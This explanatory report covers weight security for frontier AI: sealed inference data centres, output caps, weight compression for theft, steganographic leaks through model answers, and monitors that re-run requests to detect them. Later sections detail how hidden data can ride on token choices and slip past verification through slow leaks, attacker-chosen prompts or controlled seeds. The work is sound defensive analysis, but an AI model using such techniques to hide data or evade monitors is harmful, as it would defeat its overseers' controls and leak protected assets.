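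The difficulty is in the shortcuts that make real servers fast. These servers split working memory into pages, reuse earlier computation when two prompts begin the same way, and add new requests to a batch while others are still running. Keystone has to show that none of this changes the result. For an SIDC shared by several agencies, a proof that one user's text can never reach another user's answer would be especially valuable. The specification also has to allow for rounding, because accelerators can give slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order.

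RAND has also examined the wider question of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on, according to *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a Society Speaks discussion page named after the RAND study.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof about the serving software would not cover the model's judgement. Nobody can write an exact specification of a good answer, and the model's weights have little structure to reason about. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls verifying the learned component a "nonstarter" and recommends hardening the infrastructure around it. A verified SIDC would run whatever model its operator loaded, including one an attacker had sabotaged during training.

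The same essay points out that proofs show that an implementation matches its specification, but not that the specification matches the world. If the specification limits the number of bytes but doesn't cover when they leave, their timing can still leak secrets. The seL4 proofs that Daughety and colleagues relied on had this gap. Reusing computation creates a similar problem in a model server, because a quick reply, even a correct one, can reveal that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening. Releasing answers on a fixed schedule could hide this, but it would make everyone wait.

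Hardware can also differ from its design. A proof about a circuit diagram does not apply to a chip that someone altered at the factory, and an SL5 attacker could easily tamper with hardware before delivery. RAND therefore still requires physical inspection and several independent layers of defence.

Experience with verified software gives some reason not to rely on proofs alone. Inc. Russia reports that Antithesis, a software-testing company, spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found further faults by testing the verified code. Its chief executive, Will Wilson, has a commercial interest in promoting testing.

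### Why the software has to stay fixed

Until recently, proofs took so much work that they were practical only for small programs. The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of code, and Donaldson puts its proofs at about 165,000 lines, or 19 for every line of code. At that ratio, a serving program of 100,000 lines would need nearly two million lines of proof. Changes also take a lot of work. When the seL4 team added one new mechanism, re-verifying the kernel took about a person-year.

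These figures explain much of RAND's design. Builders who keep functions to a minimum have less to prove, and if they never change the software, they only have to prove it once. Partitioning reduces the work further. If accelerators can reach the outside only through a small verified gate, a flaw in the accelerators' enormous and largely secret software cannot let out more data than the gate allows, so the builders can concentrate on the gate. This protects the weights better than it protects the answers, since a compromised accelerator could still return false information through a gate that works correctly.

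AI is now lowering the cost of formal verification. Inc. Russia describes an AI tool that verified the protocol of the messaging service Signal in half a day for under $500, a job that had previously taken three specialists five months. Verifying a protocol between realms is a similar problem and may be simpler. Another AI agent, Harmonic's Aristotle, handles Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Chipmakers including Nvidia are trying out the agent. Donaldson notes that nobody has to trust the AI, because a conventional program checks each proof.

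The specification has no such safeguard. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, two of the researchers behind seL4's verification, warn that AI-written specifications may give developers false confidence, according to Inc. Russia. A valid proof of the wrong property would still pass automatic checks. For an SIDC, human experts would need to agree on what "no leak" means before a machine tries to prove it.

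If proofs become easier to produce, operators might eventually be able to update an SIDC more often. But each update would still bring new code into the facility, which gives attackers an opportunity.

### Who could live with the restrictions

Of the uses RAND recommends despite the limits on connectivity, software changes and physical access, national security fits most naturally. An intelligence analyst who asks a model to compare a hundred reports already works in a closed building and can probably wait for the answer. The agency also knows who its users are, which makes signatures and individual limits practical.

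Emergency response, which RAND also recommends, is a less obvious choice. Planners could use a sealed model to prepare for a flood or an epidemic, and would value a service that doesn't depend on the public internet. During the emergency itself, they need quick answers based on current information, which Comer and Young's delay-tolerant, intermittent service would be poorly suited to provide. An SIDC for emergencies would therefore need spare capacity and a steady inbound feed of data.

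The restrictions also limit what the model can do for any user. Many current systems work as agents that search the web, run programs and respond to what they find. Inside an SIDC, the model would have to send each command out through the release realm and wait for the result to return through intake, so a task with hundreds of steps could be very slow. Builders could put some tools inside, such as a calculator or a fixed library of documents, but each would add code to verify.

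A developer's staff could use an SIDC for ordinary questions, but they would still need something like a Weight Enclave to retrain the model or study its internals. RAND's recommendations do not cover serving the public. The diodes could carry a prompt from the public as easily as one from an analyst, but the operator could no longer rely on users being vetted and tolerating delay, as the rest of the design requires.

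### From "not possible" to "today"

In 2024, RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" for a whole AI company, including its training, research and commercial products. RAND wrote that sufficient security would take much more investment than companies seemed likely to make. The SIDC avoids most of that problem because it covers only inference, for a small group of users who are willing to wait.

New technology seems to explain less of the change. Data diodes and seL4 existed before 2024, and Daughety and colleagues had already combined a verified kernel with one-way transfer in 2021. The SIDC also resembles the tamper-proof device that RAND proposed for production models in 2024, but it is the size of a building, so it has room for ordinary accelerators. AI-assisted proof is the clearest technical advance since 2024, and it mostly reduces the work needed to use an existing method.

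The parts still have to work together. A prototype would need to show that the realms can supply data to a large model fast enough to keep its accelerators from sitting idle, and that the release hardware holds its limit under active attack. It would also have to cope with accelerator failures, which happen regularly in any large cluster. With few people on site, the operator might have to install spares from the start and leave broken accelerators in place. Replacing the model is also difficult, because a new set of weights has to enter a facility whose security depends on very little going in.

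RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), which covers a lower security level, sets out 262 controls against criminal groups and insiders and allows six to 12 months to put them in place. An SIDC faces a far stronger attacker and needs a new building, special-purpose components and proofs for the most critical of them, so "today" can only be the date on which work could begin.

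## How much output can be allowed before the weights could leak?

The SL5 draft's Weight Enclaves and RAND's inference data centres both have to send answers out, and an attacker may one day control the machines inside. The output cap, the hardware limit on outgoing data, is meant to defend against this. Answers are so much smaller than weights that a link with enough capacity for the answers can still be slow enough that the weights would take years to get through. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), a forum post, describes the simplest case: if the only wire out of a machine carries at most 100 gigabytes a day, an attacker with full control of the machine can't take more than that in a day.

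A cap on output works even if nobody notices the theft, which is why Thiergart and colleagues want it as the last line of defence around an enclave. They list "specific bandwidth thresholds" as an open question, to be worked out from the model's size and the attacker's strength, though a rough estimate takes only simple arithmetic.

### The arithmetic of a slow leak

The time a thief needs is

T = W / (k × r)

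where W is the size of the weights, k is the factor by which the thief can compress them, and r is the rate at which data may leave.

A developer might want the theft of a one-terabyte model to take at least two years, by which time newer models will probably have made it much less valuable. Two years is about 63 million seconds, so if the thief sends the weights uncompressed (k = 1), the cap has to be about 16 kilobytes per second.

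If the server sends each token as a number instead of spelling it out, each token takes about 17 bits, enough to pick one entry from a vocabulary of 100,000 (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*). The cap then allows about 7,500 tokens per second across all users of the enclave. If the thief can compress the weights 16-fold, the developer has to lower the cap by the same factor, to about 1 kilobyte, or 470 tokens, per second.

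RAND's 2024 benchmark allowed 50 gigabytes a month to leave an isolated network, an average of about 19 kilobytes per second. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take 20 months to leak, or less than six weeks if it were compressed 16-fold.

The formula overstates the risk by assuming that an attacker can use every byte of output, leaving none for real answers. It can also understate the risk in two ways. First, counting only the text would miss data hidden in timing or headers, so the exit also needs something like the gateway in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*. Second, a developer may run several enclaves, each with its own exit. An attacker who finds a flaw in software they all share could take a different part of the weights from each, so the formula should use the combined output rate of every enclave that holds the model.

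### How small can a thief make the weights?

Companies already compress models, typically by a factor of two to four, to make them faster and cheaper to run. A thief can compress them further because the stolen copy doesn't have to work straight away. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much more compression is possible in this case in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*.

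Brown and colleagues' method divides each layer's weights into small groups and replaces each group with the nearest entry from a short codebook. It then does the same to the remaining error, up to four times. The thief sends out only the codebook and the list of chosen entries, rebuilds an approximate model elsewhere, and repairs it with a little extra training. Brown and colleagues tried this on two small open models from the Chinese company Alibaba and scored the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores about 25%.

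| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5% |

The main result is that the smaller model lost only 1.6 points when compressed to 1.15 bits per weight. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. At the same size, a leading method for running models efficiently left the model performing no better than chance. Repairing the smaller model after compression took a billion tokens of training, about 0.01% of the amount used in its original training.

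The larger model did much worse, losing five points when compressed only 5-fold. It was also retrained on only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many, so the experiment can't show whether bigger models are harder to compress or just need more retraining. A state that had put in the effort to steal a frontier model would hardly cut the retraining short.

MMLU may also overstate the quality of the compressed copies. The smaller model's average error in predicting ordinary web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69 at 1.15 bits, a clear loss of quality. A frontier model is worth stealing for its lead over models that anyone can download, and a degraded copy may have lost that lead.

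For much larger models, there is less evidence, but it points the other way. Brown and colleagues compressed Meta's Llama-3-70B to 0.1 bits per weight, a 160-fold reduction, and found that the rebuilt weights were very close to the originals. They didn't have the resources to run the rebuilt model, so nobody knows whether it could still answer questions. If a model compressed 160-fold were usable, the two-year cap on a one-terabyte model would fall to about 47 tokens per second.

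The right value of k also depends on how the developer stores the weights. All these factors start from 16 bits per weight, but many servers hold models at eight or four bits, which leaves a thief less room to compress them further. If the one-terabyte model is already at eight bits, shrinking it to 1.15 bits is only a 7-fold reduction, and the cap can be around 1,070 tokens per second. A factor of 16 is therefore a cautious planning figure for a model stored at eight bits, unless results like the one for Llama hold up. The figure is also getting old, since Brown and Mazeika's 2024 workshop paper, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, had already reported it.

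Brown and colleagues also estimated how long it would take to steal a model's weights through a public chatbot. They assumed that the thief controls the server but has to hide the data in normal-looking answers to fake accounts. The model has 1.8 trillion weights (3.6 terabytes), and the thief uses up to 200,000 fake accounts a day, with ten pages of text per account and one hidden bit for every ten sent. At those upper limits, the theft would take about 16 years by their formula, or about six months if the weights were compressed 32-fold. If each account also received one image a day, stealing the compressed weights would take four days. A cap tight enough to be useful therefore more or less limits a model to text.

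### Three defences inside the weights

Brown and colleagues tried three ways of altering the weights to hinder theft. One was extra training that makes the weights less regular and so harder to compress. It raised the thief's costs by 3% to 10%, which would add at most about ten weeks to a two-year theft.

Another proposed defence was to keep rotating the weights mathematically in a way that doesn't change the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. The team found that a standard matrix calculation can put one layer's pieces back into a common form, and a short round of training then makes that layer usable again. Recovering all the layers at once proved much harder, so the defence may still make theft more difficult.

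The most successful method tested was a watermark, a hidden signature in the weights that records when and where a copy was in use. It takes a tenth of a second to add to a layer and survived moderate retraining, but the tests didn't include deliberate attempts to remove it. A watermark could help investigators trace a leak to a particular data centre, but it doesn't slow the leak, so it can't justify a looser cap on output.

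### Who fits under the cap?

Brown and colleagues' estimate of ten pages per user per day is about 6,700 tokens. The table uses this figure for a research team and a government office, and one terabyte of text a day for the public service.

| Users | Average output | Share of a 7,500-token cap | Share of a 470-token cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research team of 100 | 8 tokens per second | 0.1% | 2% |
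| Government office of 2,000 | 150 tokens per second | 2% | 33% |
| Public service | 2.6 million tokens per second | 340 times the cap | 5,500 times the cap |

The research team would stay well under either cap. The office would also fit under both, but only narrowly under the stricter one if all 2,000 people work the same eight hours, because they would then need about 460 tokens per second. The operator could make more room by letting the enclave save unused allowance overnight for use during the day. That would not help a thief much, since the total over two years stays the same.

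These figures assume that people are asking the questions, but AI agents produce far more output. If each agent produces 50 tokens per second and all of that output has to leave the enclave, the looser cap allows 150 agents at once and the stricter one allows nine. A company automating its own research would presumably want thousands, so the cap may constrain it more than a government office.

An output cap low enough to protect the weights would be far too low for public traffic. No company publishes its daily output in bytes, so the available figures are outside estimates. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* puts OpenAI's output at about one terabyte of text a day. A commenter on the same post extrapolated from older traffic figures to estimate one to ten terabytes per data centre per day, and gave the same range for the size of current models' weights. By these estimates,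 the text a data centre sends out each day is roughly as large as its model's weights. A cap has to be higher than customer traffic, so it would delay a thief by about a day, or about an hour and a half if the weights were compressed 16-fold.

Thiergart and colleagues anticipate this problem. Their cap depends on a covered model being much larger than the output that has to leave, and they say that a developer needs other controls where it isn't. This assumption adds little restriction to their proposal because they already exclude the public for other reasons.

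### Getting more answers through the same gap

An operator who can't raise the cap can try to send less output. Besides deleting the model's reasoning and handing plans to a weaker model, Thiergart and colleagues suggest combining results inside the enclave and moving systems that use a lot of data into it.

Marking test answers inside the enclave can greatly reduce the output. Suppose researchers test a model on 10,000 questions and it writes 1,000 tokens for each. The full answers come to about 21 megabytes, which would take about six hours to send under a cap of 470 tokens per second. If a program inside the enclave marks the answers and sends out only right or wrong for each question, sending the results takes little more than a second. But the marking program then runs next to the weights, where the draft calls for as little software as possible, and researchers can no longer read the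 answers to find out why the model failed.

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, describes a more ambitious scheme that uses arithmetic coding to compress the strong model's answers without losing information. The operator puts a copy of a weaker model, whose loss it could tolerate, on each side of the boundary. Both copies predict the next token of the strong model's answer. The inner side sends almost nothing when the prediction is good and a longer correction when it is poor.

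Greenblatt hoped to reach 0.1 bits per token. He imagined a future GPT-6 with 100 terabytes of weights writing a short book for every person on Earth. At 0.1 bits per token, the eight billion books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights, so even a thief who controlled the exit throughout could not get out an uncompressed copy. At one bit per token, the books would be as large as the weights. A small experiment by his colleague Fabien Roger got below one bit per token, but seemed unlikely to reach 0.1 without further measures. The model size in the example is also outdated if the commenter's range of one to ten terabytes is right.

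Rinberg and colleagues, including co-authors from Anthropic, have since taken compression much further. They halved the size of losslessly compressed answers by adapting the small model to the subject being discussed. They also reduced text to about 3% of its original size by asking the large model for a more concise version of its answer and compressing that. Choosing answers that compress well didn't reduce their quality on a coding test or a mathematics test.

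At 3%, a public service that sends one terabyte a day would need only 30 gigabytes a day. At that rate, a thief would take about a month to move a one-terabyte model out, or two days after 16-fold compression. Two days is much better than an hour and a half and may be long enough for someone to notice and cut the link, but it is still far short of two years.

Their most extreme method resembles the game Twenty Questions. A small model drafts an answer and asks the large model ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether a particular step is correct. Only the ten replies, one bit each, cross the boundary. The small model then solved between 7% and 72%, depending on the test, of the problems that it had previously got wrong and a larger model had got right.

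Much of that gain didn't come from the large model. When Rinberg and colleagues had the small model answer its own questions instead, it often did nearly as well. In comparison, the large model's replies added one to nine percentage points on five of eight tests, made no difference on one, and slightly lowered the small model's score on two. Ten bits from the large model seem to help on some problems, but they are a poor substitute for access to it.

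Arithmetic coding can also disguise stolen weights as an ordinary answer. If the inner machine sends scrambled pieces of the weights instead of a real answer, the decoder outside will turn them into fluent text on the right topic, because the weaker model supplies the wording. The user would see something like the weaker model's answer and might only find it a bit disappointing. An operator who compresses answers this way should therefore keep the formula's assumption that a thief can use the whole allowance.

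### Gateways as narrow as a serial cable

Another approach is to use a link that is physically too slow for stealing the weights. Serial ports, the old connectors for modems and laboratory instruments, suit this well. At 115,200 bits per second, a common top speed, a serial line carries about 11.5 kilobytes per second, so a one-terabyte model would take nearly three years to cross it. At 9,600 bits per second, also a common setting, it carries just under 1 kilobyte per second, almost exactly the two-year cap for a thief who can compress the weights 16-fold. The receiver has to be the slow end and outside the attacker's reach, because malicious software could speed up the sending port.

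MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* gives a similar example for leaks that a defender can't fully close. At 5 kilobits per second, a model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, would take over three years to leak. Compressing the weights to 1.15 bits each would shorten that to about six months. The same leak is more dangerous for a small model than for a large one because there are fewer bits to leak.

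At least one group appears to be building gateways like these for AI models. A Hacker News user called luiscosio, who describes working on SL5 and is presumably the draft's co-author Luis Cosio, wrote that his group was prototyping very low-bandwidth links for inference over serial, optical and audio channels. He said the aim was to work out how people might use far more dangerous models, not to be practical for today's. The comment gives no speeds or results.

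One-way links can be built from ordinary parts. HSL (2025), a maker of security hardware, sells one-way devices for serial, optical and audio connections. *A One-Way Ticket to Computer Security* describes a home-made version that the company Nelop Systems built by joining two Raspberry Pi computers with a component that passes signals as light. It carries system logs out of a protected network and lets nothing back in. Sending logs is easier than serving a model, because nobody is waiting for the logs, while a model server has to return answers to many people promptly and in the right order. Inside an SL5 facility, an audio link would also have to run over a cable, because the draft bans microphones there.

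On a 9,600-bit-per-second line, a single user would get answers faster than anyone can read. If 100 people used it at once, each would receive about four or five tokens per second, which is slower than most people read but still usable. The line would be too slow for sending images, large files or whole code repositories.

### Why RAND's experts disagreed

Rate limits on systems with access to the weights provoked what RAND called a "heated debate" among the experts interviewed for its 2024 report. Some thought limits would be extremely useful for preventing theft and would hardly affect legitimate users. Others thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. RAND didn't take a side or set out the arguments behind either view.

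Both camps could be right about how much an output limit would affect users, but for different customers. A limit that 100 researchers would never notice would shut down a public chatbot within seconds, so an expert from a company whose income depends on such a chatbot had good reason to object.

The dispute over effectiveness is harder to settle. Sceptics could point out that compression cut the thief's work by a factor of about 14 in at least one test, and that a thief doesn't always need the weights. Someone who controls the data centre can use the model there without monitoring and take away the answers, as Redwood Research concedes, or collect enough answers to train an imitation. A cap on network output also doesn't stop a guard from carrying out a drive.

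Supporters can accept all of this and still want the cap. Greenblatt, who stresses that he is not a security expert, gave the cap about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break in physically, and about a 60% chance of being a useful extra layer of security even without a firm guarantee. Forcing a remote attacker to send people in would be a considerable gain because an SL5 site is so closely guarded.

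*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic, which serves the public, already limits outgoing data. The paper recommends limiting every outbound channel and requiring each message that leaves the server to match an incoming request. Anthropic can't set its limit below its customers' traffic, so the limit gives it time to detect a theft and respond. A service for a small closed group can set a limit low enough to nearly prevent theft. The description of output limits as an incredibly useful tool therefore fits a sealed research network much better than a service with millions of users.

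### Secrets small enough to slip through

An output cap protects only large data. A typical encryption key is 32 bytes and would cross even a link limited to 470 tokens per second in about a thirtieth of a second. Passwords, staff lists and the addresses of other machines are almost as small.

A leaked key can make the output cap ineffective. A thief who stole one of the encrypted drives that carry weights between enclaves, and got its key out through the capped link, would have the whole model without sending any of it over a network. The draft therefore requires each accelerator to keep its keys in a dedicated secure component that the host computer can't read. The drive keys need at least as much protection.

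The same weakness applies to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Such insights halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some of the most valuable are also the shortest. The attention mechanism behind modern language models is compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that insights have no natural "size defense". Even a complete training pipeline is much smaller than a model. One with 50,000 lines of code takes up perhaps two megabytes, which an attacker could send out under the stricter cap in just over half an hour.

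Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately. A stolen insight is useful only to an organisation with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but that organisation can use it in every model it builds afterwards. The insight may therefore be more valuable to a rival state with its own AI industry.

Since size does not protect these secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues focus mainly on compartmentalisation, dividing up information so that few people or machines hold all of it. They drew on 20 experts and catalogued 44 ways to steal insights, many of which need no hacking. Employees reveal information in conversation, at conferences or on a visible screen. At the two highest levels of protection, a company might have to work in shielded facilities, vet its staff to government standards and restrict where researchers travel and whom they talk to. Security is likely to conflict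 with productivity more than it does for weights, because the secrets are in the researchers' heads and daily conversations.

Serving a model makes research secrets even harder to protect. A model that helps with its developer's research will see unpublished methods in its prompts and may have learned others in training. It could repeat them in an ordinary answer of a few hundred words. When the users are the developer's own researchers, the answer stays inside the sealed network, among people who may already know the method. But answers to a government office would leave the network through the output cap and could include these methods, so a developer that wanted to serve such an office might first have to keep its research secrets out of the model.

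## Can weights hidden in ordinary answers be detected?

An output cap has to be strict because the operator can't tell how much of the outgoing traffic is hidden data. If the operator could show that a server's answers contained almost no hidden data, a much looser cap would give the same protection. Inference verification is meant to show this. A trusted machine re-runs logged requests and checks that the answers are what the model would have produced. In tests on models with up to 32 billion weights, this cut the room for hidden data by a factor of roughly 60 to 250, depending on the model and the prompts.

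### How an answer can carry something else

Several words would fit at many points in a sentence. A server working normally picks one at random, favouring words to which the model assigns a higher probability. An attacker who controlled the server could instead use the stolen data to choose the words, and an accomplice who received the answer could recover the data from them. Hiding a message in ordinary-looking material is called steganography.

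Reading the answers more carefully is not a reliable defence. A theorem from 2002 shows that if ordinary cryptography works, then for any practical inspection of the text, some hiding scheme would evade it. But a scheme that imitates honest output perfectly can't carry more information than there is randomness in that output, so a defender can block such a scheme by removing the randomness.

The thief also needs a way to collect the answers. On a public service, an account is enough, but in a closed group the thief needs a spy among the vetted users or malicious software on one of their computers. If the model is used only inside the developer's sealed network, someone would still have to get the hidden data out.

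### Re-running the request

A model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and separate sampling software uses the scores and random numbers to choose the next token. A starting value called the seed determines all the random numbers, so anyone with the same weights, prompt and seed should get the same answer.

Roy Rinberg, who later led the Twenty Questions experiment, and four colleagues turned this into a security check in November 2025. It works like this:

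1. A server outside the attacker's control logs each prompt, answer and seed, along with the exact versions of the model and software.
2. An isolated verification server picks a random sample from the log and keeps its selection secret.
3. It feeds each sampled prompt and answer together through a trusted copy of the model, which gives the scores at every position in the answer.
4. For each token, it works out which choice the seed prescribes and how likely an honest server would have been to send the token in the log.
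5. Security staff investigate if too many tokens look unlikely.

Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it because the verifier already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens in one pass. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper from an overlapping team, reports that this is usually three to five times faster than generating the tokens one by one. Cryptographic proofs of honest computation also exist but are far too slow. One system would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights.

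The sample of answers to check can be small. If 1% of answers carried hidden data, a sample of about 460 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of about 12,500 would have the same chance of including at least 100. Rinberg's team estimates that a large provider would need one GPU to check answers for every 200,000 GPUs serving them.

For the scoring in step 4, Karvonen and colleagues use the sampling rule built into most current serving software. For each token *i*, the server computes

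z(i) = ℓ(i) + T × g(i)

where ℓ is the model's score, T is the temperature (a setting that controls how varied the answers are) and g is a random number derived from the seed. The server sends the token with the highest z. The verifier recomputes these values and measures the gap between the winner and the token that the server actually sent. The gap is zero if they are the same token. A small gap means that two tokens were nearly tied and a rounding difference could have swapped them, while a large gap is hard to explain innocently.

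### Why honest servers disagree

Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each step, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order in which an accelerator adds numbers often depends on how many other requests are in the same batch, which changes from moment to moment. Different chips and software versions also add in different orders. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, also vary because the other requests in a batch can affect which parts a token uses.

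These differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and after one changed token the rest of the answer may differ too. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times with random sampling switched off, and got 80 different answers. The verifier avoids this problem by scoring each token in the context of the answer that was actually sent. With this method, more than 98% of tokens match exactly, and where they differ there are usually only two or three candidates.

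A thief can hide weight data in the choice among tokens that the verifier would accept. If the verifier would accept A different tokens at some position, the choice can carry at most log₂(A) bits. That is zero bits for one acceptable token, one bit for two and three bits for eight. Without a verifier, the thief can choose from the whole vocabulary, which allows about 17 bits per token.

The amount of variation depends heavily on the site. When Rinberg's team repeatedly sent one prompt with a fixed seed to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, about 5% of the branching points they mapped had more than one continuation. With a small Llama model on their own machine, the figure was 0.2%. A sealed data centre with identical chips and fixed software should be closer to the Llama result, which is an advantage over a busy public service.

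### The limit that Rinberg's team found

To get a limit that holds against any hiding method, the team modeled the theft as a game. The attacker, who controls the serving machine, receives a random string of bits that stands in for the weights and must hide it in answers so that an outside accomplice can recover it. A "warden" inspects the answers, and the attacker loses if the warden raises an alarm.

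The proof is essentially a counting argument. If the warden would accept only 1,000 different answers to a prompt, then choosing among them can convey at most about 10 bits, whatever the code. The proof doesn't establish how many answers a real verifier accepts, so the team had to measure that.

The experiments used two Llama and two Qwen models, with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, and 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The verifier classed each token as safe, suspicious or dangerous. A suspicious token was unlikely given the seed but still among the model's top few choices, while a dangerous one was unlikely and further down the list. On the largest model, the verifier left less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum capacity for hidden data, which would slow the theft of weights by a factor of more than 200. Prompts of up to 12,000 tokens weakened the result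 only slightly.

The team reports a false-positive rate below 0.01%, meaning that fewer than one in 10,000 honest tokens is wrongly classed as dangerous. The headline result also allows up to another 0.5% of honest tokens to be classed as suspicious, or two or three in a 500-token answer.

The team's time estimates depend on how one measures traffic. A token takes up about 36 bits as ordinary text but can carry at most 17 bits of stolen data, so a service that sends a terabyte of text a day could leak a one-terabyte model in about two days without verification and in over a year with it. The shorter estimates, one day without verification and 200 days with it, are right only if the terabyte counts tokens in their compact 17-bit form. Verification slows the leak 200-fold in both cases.

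That ratio did not hold in every later test. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (Kezins, 2026) repeated the test on six models. With ordinary prompts, the slowdown ranged from 146 to 254 times, and the lowest figure came from a 30-billion-weight Qwen model like the one that produced the original ratio. When the attacker chose the prompts, the slowdown fell to between 60 and 118 times. Kezins suggests adjusting the verifier's tolerance to how uncertain the model is at each token, but doesn't test this. Until someone does, 60 seems a safer planning figure than 200 for any service where an attacker might submit prompts.

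### False alarms and patient thieves

A public service sending a terabyte of text a day produces over 200 billion tokens. At a rate of one false alarm in 10,000 tokens, checking all of them would raise more than 20 million false alarms daily. If the operator ignores isolated alarms, a thief who leaks the weights slowly can avoid detection. Rinberg's team left open how to combine evidence from many answers.

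Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, propose a way to do it. Their monitor resembles a gambler who bets against the server's honesty at odds that are fair or slightly unfavourable. It starts with a stake of 1. After each answer, it multiplies the stake by

1 + λ × (A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch with a wide gap, and 0 otherwise. q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain such a mismatch, and λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor sets using only earlier answers. The monitor runs seven of these bets in parallel, each with a different definition of "wide", and averages them.

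If the server is honest, the stake has no tendency to grow, so by a standard result in probability, the chance of it ever reaching 200 is at most 1 in 200. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for errors in estimating q, so the chance of even one false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

They tried it on four models, with 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each setting. An attacker who didn't know the seeds was caught every time, typically within 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew them could hide much better:

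| Model | Honest tokens that differ | Slow leak: caught | Medium leak: caught | Faster leak: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 0.007 bits per token: 0% | 0.018: 46% | 0.036: 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 0.010: 6% | 0.026: 100% | 0.047: 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 0.007: 0% | 0.017: 0% | 0.030: 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 0.010: 0% | 0.024: 0% | 0.046: 2% |

The monitor did worst on the two models whose honest output varied most. Both are mixture-of-experts models, but four models are too few to show that this design is the cause. With a longer stream, the monitor might catch some of the leaks it missed.

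At 0.03 bits per token, the fastest rate that went entirely unnoticed, an enclave sending 470 tokens per second would need more than 1,000 years to leak a one-terabyte model, even if the model were first compressed 16-fold. But at the same rate, a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,400 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested the simplest alarm based on the earlier method, which goes off at the first dangerous token. It never detected the attacker without the seeds, yet it went off in at least 98% of the honest streams. Rinberg's team never proposed that rule, so this isn't quite a fair test of their method. The result does support the lower reading of their false-positive rate. A rate of one in 10,000 would produce about five false alarms per Llama stream on average, and the observed share of streams with an alarm fits an average of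 about four.

The 1% guarantee holds only if the operator estimates q while the server is known to be uncompromised, and the model, software and mix of prompts then stay the same. This is hard to meet at SL5 because an attacker could tamper with the hardware before delivery, leaving no uncompromised period. The operator would then have to estimate q on machines from a separate supply chain, which might round differently.

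### How much more output a check would buy

The earlier goal was to make the theft of a one-terabyte model take two years. If the thief compresses the weights 16-fold, the factor that Brown and Mazeika reported, meeting that goal without verification limits the enclave to about 470 tokens per second. If verification slows the thief by a factor of 200, the limit rises to about 93,000.

That would let the enclave support about 1,900 AI agents instead of nine, at 50 tokens per second each, which is enough for a serious programme of automated research. A public service sending 2.6 million tokens per second would still be 28 times over the limit, and its compressed model could leak in about 26 days.

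But an operator who used the whole allowance would be relying completely on the check. The table gives the time needed to steal the compressed model under different caps:

| Cap (tokens per second) | Agents at once | If the check slows theft 200-fold | If it slows theft 60-fold | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 470 | 9 | 400 years | 120 years | 2 years |
| 4,700 | 94 | 40 years | 12 years | 10 weeks |
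| 28,000 | 560 | 7 years | 2 years | 12 days |
| 93,000 | 1,900 | 2 years | 7 months | 4 days |

A physical cap, such as a slow serial link, holds even if no one understands the attack. The 200-fold slowdown, by contrast, is an average over particular models and prompts, and it holds only if several other parts of the system work correctly.

Rinberg's team lists those dependencies. The verification server must be honest, which means protecting it from whatever compromised the serving machines. It also holds a copy of the weights, so its outgoing data needs a tight cap too, which is workable because it only has to report a verdict. The log must record what was really sent, and every answer must correspond to a request. The attacker must not be able to predict which answers the verifier will check. The attacker must also be unable to influence the seeds, since someone who could try many seeds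 could steer an answer and still pass the check. The paper is inconsistent about seeds, because its main threat model allows outside users to set them. An operator should follow the stricter version and not let users set seeds.

The team advises, among other things, hiding the model's internal scores from users. RAND's 2024 interface for ordinary serving would have let users see them. Withholding the scores would have defeated the attacks that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested, but they warn that a slower attack could work without them.

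The timing of checks also matters, because sampling detects a theft only after some of the data has gone. Rinberg's team suggests that the verifier could be almost entirely cut off from the serving system and connect only at set times. With a cap of 93,000 tokens per second, a thief who didn't mind being discovered would finish in four days, so a weekly check would come too late.

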